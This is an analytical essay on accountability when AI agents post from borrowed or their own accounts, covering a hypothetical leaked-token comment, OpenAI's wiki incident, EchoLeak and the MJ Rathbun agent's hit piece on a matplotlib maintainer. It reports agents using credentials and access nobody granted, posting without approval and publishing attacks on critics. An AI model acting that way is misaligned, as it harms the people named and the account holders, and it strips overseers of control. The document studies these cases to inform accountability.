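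Surviving copies can show what was posted after the originals are deleted. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers rebuilt the deleted pages from the edit history of DseWiki, the German wiki where OpenAI's agents had posted. Without that history, outsiders would know much less about the case.

The same persistence is harmful when the text contains a secret. Fortune (2026) describes how agents linked to the same activity sent many requests to a Vanderbilt University website, which wrote one user's access key into a log that anyone could read. The log belonged to the university, so neither the key's owner nor the agents' operator could delete the entry themselves. The owner could only revoke the key to make it useless.

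### Should an agent delete its own mistake?

There is a good case for letting the agent delete the message without asking first. It may notice its mistake within seconds, when almost nobody has read the message, whereas Ruth didn't hear about the comment for 19 hours. A person who posts in the wrong channel normally deletes the message and apologises, and colleagues would find it odd if that person left it up while asking for permission.

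But an agent that removes a post quietly also hides the error. The bug tracker's log would show that Ruth's account had posted an accusation and deleted it a minute later, as if Ruth had had second thoughts. The agent would also be using her token again without permission. And it would be relying on the judgement that had just failed, so deleting the post could be another mistake.

A leaked password is the hardest case for both positions. Suppose the agent copied a database password from the failed test's log into its comment. The tracker emails the comment to 12 people at 14:07, and after that two people a minute open the page.

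Quietly deleting the comment fails even in this case, which seems to favour it most. If the agent deletes the comment at 14:08 and tells nobody, the password still works and 12 copies of it stay in inboxes, perhaps for years. That could easily be worse than leaving the comment up, because a colleague would probably have seen the password and reported it.

If the agent leaves the comment up and asks Tom, who is at lunch until 15:00, more than 100 people may read the password before anyone acts. The agent can instead alert the engineer on call, who changes the password at 14:30. Deleting the comment at 14:08 would then have kept the password from about 44 readers in the meantime. That helps somewhat, though those readers all work for the company and deletion would leave the 12 emails in place. On a public GitHub page, strangers run programs that look for new passwords, so leaving the comment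 up for even a minute may be too long.

An agent should report its mistake immediately, whether or not it also removes the message. It should remove the message only if it posted from its own account and its operator has approved such removals beforehand. The operator can make removal safer by providing a single "retract" tool that saves a copy, takes the message down and alerts a person, so that the agent can't remove a message without leaving a record.

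If the post is under Ruth's name, the agent should leave its removal to Ruth or an administrator, even though she would probably want the password gone and the agent has already used her token once. Few people would blame a colleague who removed the post for her, but assuming she would agree is the kind of reasoning that leads agents to post without asking in the first place. Once somebody has changed the password, waiting a few more minutes does little harm. The rule is hardest to defend at 2 a.m., when the password is on a public page and nobody is awake to change it. An operator who worries about that should have somebody on call.

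### A record of what happened

Somebody should write the incident down while the logs still exist. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, propose a way to do this. They borrow from fields such as aviation, where investigators look for a chain of causes behind an accident and don't stop at the last person who made a mistake. They sort the causes into three types:

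- System factors come from how developers built the agent. They include its training, its system prompt and its scaffolding, the code that connects the model to its tools.
- Contextual factors come from the situation, such as a vague task, too many tools or a web page with hidden instructions.
- Cognitive errors are failures in what the agent did with all this. It may fail to observe something, to understand it, to make a sound decision or to carry the decision out properly.

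"Cognitive" describes behaviour here and doesn't imply that an agent thinks as a person does. Any of the four errors could have produced the comment on the bug report. Tom's agent may have missed Ruth's name in the settings file. It may have seen the name but not realised that the comment would appear under it. It may have understood this and posted anyway. Or it may have meant to save a draft and used the wrong command. A clear label on the token would help if the agent had missed the name, but not if it had understood whose name would appear and posted anyway.

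Investigators often can't tell such errors apart without the agent's logs. Ezell and colleagues give the example of EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let a malicious email extract confidential data. Public information doesn't show whether Copilot mistook the email's hidden instructions for its user's or recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway. The model's written reasoning might show which happened, although Ezell and colleagues caution that such reasoning doesn't always match what caused the model's behaviour.

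They recommend keeping three kinds of information. Activity logs cover the prompts, the reasoning, the actions and each tool's output. System documentation covers the exact version of the model and software and any recent changes to them. Tool information covers what each tool could do, what the agent tried to do with it, and how it got access. Much of this is private, so they separate what belongs in a report from what a company should hold back for investigators. For instance, the third team could see a report with Tom's other conversations removed, while the security staff kept the full log.

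Their examples of how an agent might get access to a tool are that it needed none, that the user or the developer supplied a credential, or that the agent made its own account. None of these fits a token that the agent found in a file. A record for wrong-account posts needs that option too. Ruth's employer might fill one in like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| What happened | An agent commented on a bug report from Ruth's account and blamed another team for a failed test |
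| When | Posted June 9, 14:07. The team it blamed noticed on June 10, 9:20 |
| Task | Tom asked why the test kept failing |
| Approval | None |
| Credential | A bug tracker token that Ruth created on March 3 |
| How the agent got it | Found it in a settings file on the shared machine |
| Versions and tools | Model and software versions from the run log. The agent could read files and run commands |
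| Readers | Open to all 400 employees. The tracker emailed 12 of them |
| Harm so far | The third team spent an hour checking its change |
| System factors | The software let the agent use any credential it could read. The system prompt didn't mention credentials |
| Contextual factors | Ruth had left the token behind. Tom didn't say where he wanted the answer |
| Cognitive error | Probably decision-making. The agent's reasoning mentions Ruth's name before it posts |
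| Response on June 10 | 9:31, Tom stops the agent. 9:36, security saves the comment and logs. 9:41, Ruth revokes the token. 9:55, she posts a correction. 10:05, she writes to the third team and the 12 recipients |
| Remaining copies | 12 emails and a quotation in one reply |
| Other posts | One comment from May 19, which a different agent made with the same token |
| Records kept | Full run log, login records and tracker history, until security closes the case |
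| Still unknown | Whether the third team's change caused the failure, and who ran the agent in May |

The row on records is easy to neglect. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping complete logs for a standard period and extending it if somebody opens an investigation. In 2025, Anthropic's standard period was 30 days, and it had agreed to store nothing for some business customers. Thirty days may be too short, because a wrong-account post can go unnoticed for weeks, as the one in kody-w's name did. When Ruth's employer finds the comment from May 19, a 30-day log has about a week left before it is deleted. Ezell and colleagues also recommend longer storage for agents that can use people's accounts, which seems right for any agent that can publish.

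### What OpenAI disclosed, and when

Deciding whom to tell is harder when there are thousands of messages on somebody else's website. From mid-May 2026, OpenAI's agents used DseWiki to exchange messages about the tests they were taking. The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE. Estimates of the agents' output range from more than 15,000 edits to nearly 20,000 posts, the figure in a letter from Senator Blumenthal's office (2026).

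Anyone can edit the wiki, so the agents didn't need someone else's login. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that about half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, such as OpenAIResearcher. That name identified the right company, but most readers would assume a person was using the account.

The Nightingale Collective, a group of independent researchers, published its findings on September 4. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. According to Nolan, OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured employees, but this doesn't fully address the accusation, which was about executives.

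Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reprints the company's explanation. OpenAI said it had historically treated misalignment, in which a model doesn't do what people intended, mostly as a research question and described it in research publications. It considered the wiki incident similar to cases it had already published, but it had treated the Hugging Face breach as a security incident and disclosed it publicly the next day. It said that neither it nor the wider field had a clear standard for reporting misalignment that doesn't look like a security incident.

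This explanation has some merit, because companies have long-established routines for break-ins and none for agents that fill a wiki with notes to each other. But it concerns what OpenAI owed the public and other researchers. The wiki's administrator, who was deleting pages by hand, needed to know whose agents these were and whom to ask to stop them. OpenAI could have emailed the administrator that information without waiting for an industry standard.

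On September 16, OpenAI published a policy on such disclosures, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, with six reports on model behaviour from the previous six months. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that the company was also introducing a process for reporting safety issues internally.

OpenAI also wrote to the organisations concerned, more than 100 of them by September 26. According to Zahn's *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents*, OpenAI sends a notice when a model has bypassed an organisation's security controls without authorisation or affected the availability of its services, and it leans towards sending one when in doubt. It sorts the cases into five groups, including "agent spam" (posts on other people's websites) and the use of exposed credentials. Under these criteria, a comment made with a stolen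 token would probably lead to a notice, but a single polite bug report from a user's own login probably wouldn't.

OpenAI's agents accessed four Australian government websites without authorisation in June. OpenAI's review found this in mid-August, but the company notified the agencies only between September 10 and 24, roughly four to six weeks later. By then, an organisation that keeps logs for only 30 days could have had no record of the access. OpenAI may have needed some of that time to establish what had happened, but a short early warning would have let the agencies save their records.

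Part of the delay comes from searching so late. According to Zahn, OpenAI is working backwards through its records with about 7,000 processors, at a cost of more than half a million dollars a day. Three rounds of AI review narrow down the cases before a person looks at them. Prokerala's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026) quotes OpenAI's concession that some of its models "did not have the ideal restrictions applied". Logging and reviewing the agents' outgoing messages as they were sent would have cost far less.

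### Does anyone have to report a single post?

Ruth's employer almost certainly doesn't have to report the comment under either of the best-known AI laws. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers of the most advanced models, not to companies that only use them. Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency office, normally within 15 days. These incidents mostly involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, but they also include a model deceiving its developer to escape control in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

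Even the wiki incident may fall outside American law. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, told Nolan that the transparency laws passed in the United States so far wouldn't cover such events. Johnston wants broader laws, so he has reason to stress the gap, but the wording of SB 53 supports him. Only its clause on deception could plausibly apply, and someone would have to show a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

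The EU's AI Act also requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Act defines these as death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The deadlines Nolan gives (15 days, or two days for the most severe incidents) come from the code of practice that accompanies the Act.

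The European Commission confirmed on September 7 that OpenAI had sent it a report about the wiki, but did not say when it arrived. TNW's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that a dormant wiki full of agents' posts doesn't fit cleanly into any of the Act's categories. Such reports also go to the authorities, not the public, so the wiki's administrator wouldn't have learned anything from them.

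European data protection law is more likely to cover a single post. If an agent sends a note about a colleague's sick leave to a whole department, the employer may have to notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of finding out, unless the mistake is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. The duty depends on what the message reveals and is the same whether a person or an agent sent it.

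Public databases accept a wider range of cases, but they depend on news reports and volunteers. According to Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, the AI Incident Database added 148 entries between May and July 2026, including eleven in the group for agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse. Atherton warns that such numbers partly reflect what the editors chose to research, so they don't measure how often incidents happen.

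One of the eleven is the Meta case, Incident 1471. Its title describes an agent whose advice allegedly exposed sensitive data but omits that the agent posted the advice without approval, so someone searching the titles for unauthorised posts would miss it.

The OECD's incident monitor covers the wiki in an entry called *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki*. The entry classifies the case as an incident partly because the agents disrupted "critical online infrastructure". An AI model wrote that reasoning, and the phrase overstates the importance of a site with 20 edits in ten years.

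Both databases mainly cover incidents that caused harm, so they tend to leave out posts that happened to cause none, such as nibzard's bug report. Aviation's reporting systems also collect near misses, because the same fault may cause an accident next time. Ruth's employer could do the same for its own agents with a shorter version of the incident record. The fields covering the credential, how the agent got it and who approved the message would be enough to find the next token somebody has left on a shared machine.

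## Who is answerable for what the agent posted?

The incident record for the comment on the bug report lists Ruth's and Tom's mistakes and a weakness in the agent's software. It doesn't establish who owes the third team an apology, or who would have to pay if somebody had lost a job because of the comment.

Being answerable can mean having to explain what happened, put it right, pay for the damage or take the blame, and these duties can fall on different people. Ruth had to revoke the token because it was hers, but that doesn't make the accusation her fault. To decide who should pay or take the blame, it helps to ask how much control each party had over the agent, what they knew, and whether they could have prevented the post.

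The account holder, the operator, the model's developer or the platform could be answerable for what an agent posted. All four are hard to hold responsible in the matplotlib case of February 2026, where the agent had its own accounts and nobody knew who ran it.

### The attack by MJ Rathbun

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of the charting library matplotlib. Willison (2026) reports in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun opened a pull request there in response to an issue labelled "Good first issue" about a possible minor speed-up. The code was clearly AI-generated, and Shambaugh closed the request. According to PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request*, the issue was open only to human contributors.

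The agent, which went by the name MJ Rathbun, replied with a link to a post on its own blog. The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents* reports that the agent had searched Shambaugh's past contributions for material and accused him of hypocrisy and selfishness. The post was about 1,100 words and contained obvious factual errors.

Shambaugh replied on his blog, The Shamblog, in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, where he describes himself as unusually well prepared. He had already recognised the author as an AI agent, so he didn't have to worry that an obsessive stranger might come after him, and he had hours free that day to write a reply. He thinks the reply worked, but he says "the next thousand people won't be ready".

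The news site Ars Technica then covered the story using quotations that an AI model had made up and attributed to Shambaugh. It retracted the article, and the reporter apologised. Shambaugh sees this as accountability working, because readers knew whom to be angry with and the publication had a reputation to protect. He had no similar way to put pressure on the agent.

With a reader's help, he also collected the agent's activity on GitHub. The agent had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and had published the attack eight hours in. It also posted an apology during that time but left the attack online.

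Shambaugh asked the operator to come forward, anonymously if they preferred, and suggested a way to prove they were the operator. They would send him a unique key and then post the same key from one of the agent's accounts. This is a better test than the made-up word in the Fedora case, because only somebody who controlled the account could pass it.

The operator came forward in mid-February in a post on the agent's blog. The AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) reprints Shambaugh's article about this, which quotes the operator at length. The operator had set up the agent on OpenClaw as a "social experiment" to see whether it could find and fix bugs in scientific software. It ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, and the operator switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything it did.

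The operator had told the agent to check GitHub for mentions, open pull requests, answer comments and blog often about its work. When it reported a comment, they usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". They said they had neither ordered the attack nor read it before publication. When the agent reported the angry reaction, they told it to act more professionally. They left it running for six days after the attack and never explained why.

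They also published the file that defined the agent's personality. It called the agent a "scientific programming God" and told it to have strong opinions, champion free speech and not "stand down" when it was right. Its "only real rule" was not to be an asshole or leak private material. The file invited the agent to edit it. Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file was, since people usually need elaborate tricks to make a model behave badly.

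### Was anyone supervising it?

The claim that nobody ordered the attack comes from the agent's anonymous operator, who has a good reason to make it. In a comment under Schneier's *Malicious AI* (2026), Daniel Feenberg objected that nobody could call the agent autonomous without seeing its prompt. The operator's statement also contains the words "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", which, as written, admit to directing the agent. The surrounding clauses are denials, so the operator probably left out a "not".

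Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an agent.

The attack drew on wide research and appeared too quickly for a person to have produced it by hand. Its style was typical of AI writing, whereas the operator's own post had spelling mistakes and used a different kind of apostrophe. The agent also apologised and attacked nobody else, which doesn't look like the work of a troll. But the operator could have sent the agent a message at any point in the 59 hours, and nobody outside has seen the agent's logs. Somebody also created a cryptocurrency named after the agent within two hours of the story spreading, though Shambaugh suspects that unrelated opportunists did this.

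The timing and style are good evidence that a model wrote the post, but weak evidence that nobody asked for it, because an operator can order an attack with a one-line instruction. As in the Fedora case, only the run log could settle whether someone asked for the post.

The operator is responsible whether or not they ordered the attack. If they did, they acted maliciously and are to blame for it much as if they had written it. If they didn't, they were careless, because they told an agent with a combative personality to answer people without asking first and then didn't read what it published. In either case, the operator owes Shambaugh an explanation and a correction.

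### Why the agent's own account didn't help

The post under MJ Rathbun's name misled nobody about whose account it was, and no innocent person got the complaints. But Shambaugh had no person to complain to. He could reply to the account, and the agent might apologise or argue, but it had no savings or job to lose, and its operator could replace a damaged reputation by giving it a new name.

The separate account even protected the operator, because it kept the agent away from their personal data and didn't link their name to the attack. They could read about the scandal, decide how much to admit and disappear again. Shambaugh found some clues to the operator's identity but didn't publish them, because he didn't want a witch hunt.

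When an agent posts from its own account, readers can see which agent posted. But somebody can be held accountable only if the platform, or somebody else a harmed person can ask, knows who runs the agent. Shambaugh wants rules that require agents to identify themselves, make them traceable to an owner, and hold operators liable for them, and he wants platforms to be obliged to enforce those rules. He asked the operator to shut the agent down, which the operator seems to have done, and asked GitHub to keep the account as a public record.

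### If an AI can't be responsible

Feenberg also argued that an AI can't take responsibility for anything, "any more than a typewriter can", so any blame belongs to the human. An agent that owns nothing can't pay a fine, and punishing one copy of a model is unlikely to deter the others.

The agent disagreed with part of this. In a comment on GitHub, it argued that a boss can warn or dismiss a subordinate who misbehaves, whereas its operator could do little except add a note to its prompt. It also argued that the operator was less responsible because the guidance to stop arguing had come only after the attack. Shambaugh found the comment confused, since the agent also claimed in it to have deployed itself. Both arguments are weak. An operator can switch an agent off, and giving guidance only after the damage usually makes an operator more to blame.

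A better objection to the typewriter comparison is that a typewriter doesn't choose the words. If the operator's story is true, nobody chose to accuse Shambaugh of hypocrisy. The philosopher Andreas Matthias (2004) called this a responsibility gap, in which the machine can't be responsible and no person had enough control over what it did to deserve the blame.

The gap is real for blame but much smaller for the other duties. People already have to repair harm they didn't choose. An employer generally pays for what employees do wrong in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful, and in many places a dog's owner pays for a bite. An operator could likewise owe a correction or compensation for an agent's post even if the operator did nothing wrong.

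If an AI can't be responsible, then saying "the agent did it" explains what happened but doesn't excuse anyone. California has a similar law. Under AB 316, in force since January 2026, people sued for harm involving an AI system they developed, modified or used can't defend themselves by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else caused it.

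The European Parliament suggested a different approach in 2017, when it asked for a study of whether the most sophisticated robots should eventually have their own legal status. This status could help injured people if each robot were insured. Otherwise, it would mostly help operators, who could say the robot was liable even though it had no money to pay damages.

### Account holder or operator?

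GitHub's terms of service make users responsible for everything that happens under their accounts. The terms allow machine accounts, which run only automated tasks, but a human must create the account, accept the terms for it, supply a valid email address and answer for its actions. If several people direct a machine account, its owner is still ultimately responsible.

This rule is practical because the platform can find the account holder but often can't find anyone else, and because it gives people a reason to look after their passwords. It fits the incident in nibzard's bug report well, since nibzard owned the account, ran the agent and could have logged out of gh before going to bed.

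It fits Ruth's case badly. She had no control over Tom's agent and didn't know it existed. She could have prevented the comment by deleting her token in March, but failing to do that is a much smaller wrong than accusing colleagues in public. The terms are also only a contract between a user and a platform. Similar terms might let the bug tracker suspend her account, but they wouldn't by themselves give the third team a claim against her.

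The operator usually has more control. It chooses the model and the tools, decides which credentials the agent can reach, and can require approval before anything goes out. It can't predict a particular post, but it can know about the general risk, because Anthropic has published examples of Claude Opus 4.6 using tokens nobody gave it. Prevention is often easy too. For example, MJ Rathbun's operator could have set the agent to save its blog posts as drafts.

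The case against holding the operator answerable is strongest when it took sensible precautions and they failed. A small company might reasonably fail to expect an agent to take credentials from the memory of other programs, as early versions of Claude Mythos Preview did. A stranger can also trick an agent, as happened to Ash, and then the stranger deserves most of the blame. But the operator can still stop the agent and produce the log, so it should have to do both even when it did nothing wrong.

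Tom's role is easy to overlook because he was neither the account holder nor the operator. He decided what to ask for, but asking for a diagnosis doesn't make him the author of an accusation. He would deserve more blame if he had told the agent to make sure the third team heard about it.

### The developer and the platform

A developer has less control over a single post but influences all of them through training. If a model tends to search for access tokens when a login fails, thousands of operators will have the same problem, and only the developer can fix it in the model itself. The developer also knows the most about this tendency. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing its findings, but a warning deep in a long technical report doesn't shift the whole risk to a customer who has never opened it.

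However, a developer can't see what credentials an operator leaves accessible to the agent, and may be unable to monitor a model that people download and run themselves. In the matplotlib case, it isn't clear which company's model wrote the attack, and the agent's personality file came from its operator and perhaps the agent itself. Developers should be responsible for their models' foreseeable tendencies that they could have reduced. When a developer also runs the agent, as OpenAI did with the agents on the German wiki, it should be answerable as the operator too.

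Platforms decide who may open an account and which names readers see, but they can hardly know before publication that a bug report lacks the account owner's approval. They can remove the post once somebody complains. The law in the United States and Europe partly reflects this. American law generally shields a site from liability for what its users post. European law also shields hosting services, but they can lose that protection if they learn of illegal content and don't act quickly.

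Holding platforms liable from the start would push them to screen every message or demand identity documents from every contributor. Many good open-source contributors use pseudonyms, some for serious reasons. A platform could instead keep a private, verified contact for each machine account and disclose it when a court orders it to.

### Agency law and the airline's chatbot

Under apparent authority, a legal doctrine older than computers, one person's words can bind another. If a company makes Ruth its buyer and she accepts a supplier's offer, the company is generally bound even if it had privately told her not to accept it. The supplier must reasonably believe that she can speak for the company, and that belief must come from something the company said or did.

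This only partly fits a message from an AI agent. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency* (2006), which American courts often follow, a computer program is an instrument of whoever uses it and can't be an agent in the legal sense. But a court could reason in a similar way. If the employer connects an AI agent to its purchasing account and lets it answer suppliers for months, a supplier can reasonably rely on the next answer. It would be harder to hold Ruth to a message sent with a token she had forgotten, because forgetting a token gives nobody reason to believe that an agent may speak for her.

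The best-known decision about a company's chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, from February 2024. After a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that customers could claim the discount within 90 days of buying a ticket, but under the policy on a page it linked to, they couldn't claim after travelling. Moffatt bought the tickets, and the airline refused the discount.

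Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. A British Columbia tribunal took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the claim "a remarkable submission". It found that the airline had been careless about the chatbot's accuracy and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

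That was a small-claims ruling, which doesn't bind other courts. It was also an easy case in one respect, because the chatbot was on Air Canada's own website, so nobody could doubt who ran it.

### An agent inside a customer's account

*Amazon v. Perplexity* is closer to the problem of borrowed logins. Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity, has an agent called the Assistant that can shop on Amazon through a customer's account when the customer asks. Amazon had told Perplexity that it didn't allow this. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) reports that Perplexity declined to add a label that would have let Amazon identify and block the Assistant.

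Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, and a similar California law. It could cite a 2016 ruling against Power Ventures, which Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains let a platform shut out a third party even if users had willingly given that party their logins. On March 9, 2026, a district judge temporarily barred the Assistant from customers' accounts. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State, Federal Law* (2026) says the central question is whether the customer's permission was enough without Amazon's.

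The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, lifted that ban on August 4 after asking a different question, which was who had "accessed" Amazon's computers. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes the steps. The browser on the customer's computer fetches a page from Amazon. The Assistant sends a screenshot to Perplexity's servers, which send back an instruction, and the browser carries it out. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly, so the court concluded that it was the customer who accessed Amazon, with the Assistant's help.

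The Assistant couldn't be answerable either. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) reports that the court held that, however advanced the Assistant is, "it is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary customers criminals for using an agent.

On this reasoning, nibzard, not OpenAI, accessed GitHub when Codex filed its bug report, because Codex ran gh on nibzard's own virtual machine. The answer is less clear for an agent that runs on its developer's servers and contacts the platform from there. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) notes that more autonomy, or more direct contact with the website, could change the result.

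The ruling also doesn't settle who is responsible for what an agent writes. The court limited it to the meaning of "access" in the two hacking laws and did not decide claims in tort (the law of civil wrongs, which includes defamation). It added in a footnote that Amazon could still control access through its terms of service. Eric Goldman, whose blog published McCarthy's article, points out that this may leave users exposed to claims from Amazon even if Perplexity is not liable.

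Amazon has since moved in that direction. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit left its ruling in place on September 10. On September 21, Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the court. It had also just blocked Meta's assistant, Muse, and told shoppers in a notice that an unauthorised agent breached the conditions they had agreed to. Constantin observes in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026) that both moves rely on contract law instead of hacking law. The accusation against Perplexity could matter a great deal if it concerns how the Assistant connects to Amazon, because the August ruling depends on how it does so.

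### Questions that no court has decided

The Ninth Circuit itself wrote that there was "little to no existing caselaw" on who is responsible for AI agents. No reported decision appears to settle any of these questions:

- Is an account holder liable for a post that somebody else's agent made with a token it found?
- Can an operator who never read a defamatory post be careless enough to be liable for it?
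- Does apparent authority cover a message that an agent sent from an employee's account without permission?
- How much control over an agent makes its developer, and not its user, the one who acted?

The hacking laws may not help with the first. If Tom "accessed" the bug tracker with Ruth's token, he did so without her permission, but the federal law requires intent, and he didn't know about the token. His agent can't break the law either, because it is a tool. According to Stockopedia, a judge at the June hearing in the Amazon case asked, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?" The court decided the case without having to answer.

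The nearest American decision on the second is *Walters v. OpenAI*, from 2025. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that a radio host was accused of embezzlement, and a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, partly because the journalist hadn't believed it. The ruling gives little guidance about a public post such as MJ Rathbun's, which strangers read without asking a chatbot anything.

### Four situations

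The table applies each position to a case of the kinds already described.

| Situation | Account holder | Operator | Developer | Platform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent uses its user's own token without asking (nibzard's bug report) | Responsible | Responsible, and the same person | Partly, if the model is known to post unasked | Only if it ignores a complaint |
| An agent uses a third person's token (Ruth's) | Only for leaving the token there, and for helping to put things right | Mainly responsible, for leaving the token within the agent's reach | More than in the first case, because nobody gave the model the credential | Only if it ignores a complaint |
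| The account holder denies involvement (Fedora) | Has to answer questions, but may be a victim | Mainly responsible, but unidentified | Unclear, as nobody knows which model it was | Should preserve the login records |
| Nobody knows who runs the agent (MJ Rathbun before its operator came forward) | Unknown | Mainly responsible, but out of reach | Hard to assign among several models | Should suspend the account and keep what it knows about the owner |

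The positions differ least in the first situation. nibzard had the control and an easy way to prevent the post, so it makes little difference whether one blames account holders or operators. Under every position, and in every row, the agent can't take the blame, a person who deliberately ordered a harmful post is responsible for it, and anyone who learns of the post and can stop further harm should do so.

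The two approaches differ most on Ruth's responsibility. A strict reading of platform terms makes her answerable for the whole comment, while a test based on control gives most of the responsibility to her employer, which ran the agent. The control test seems fairer. It also puts the burden on the party that can fix the software for all 400 employees, whereas blaming Ruth would at best make one person more careful.

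Responsibility in the Fedora case depends on whether the account holder ran the agent, which nobody has established. If they did, they are responsible as its operator, but if someone stole the account, the holder is one of the people harmed. It is reasonable to ask the holder for login records and an explanation, and to suspend the account's privileges in the meantime.

When nobody knows the operator, the platform has the most useful powers, even though it did the least to cause the harm. A verified contact for machine accounts would help, but a careless or malicious operator could avoid the check by registering the agent as an ordinary user. GitHub already requires a responsible human behind every machine account, but Shambaugh still had to ask strangers online to check whether the agent was theirs.
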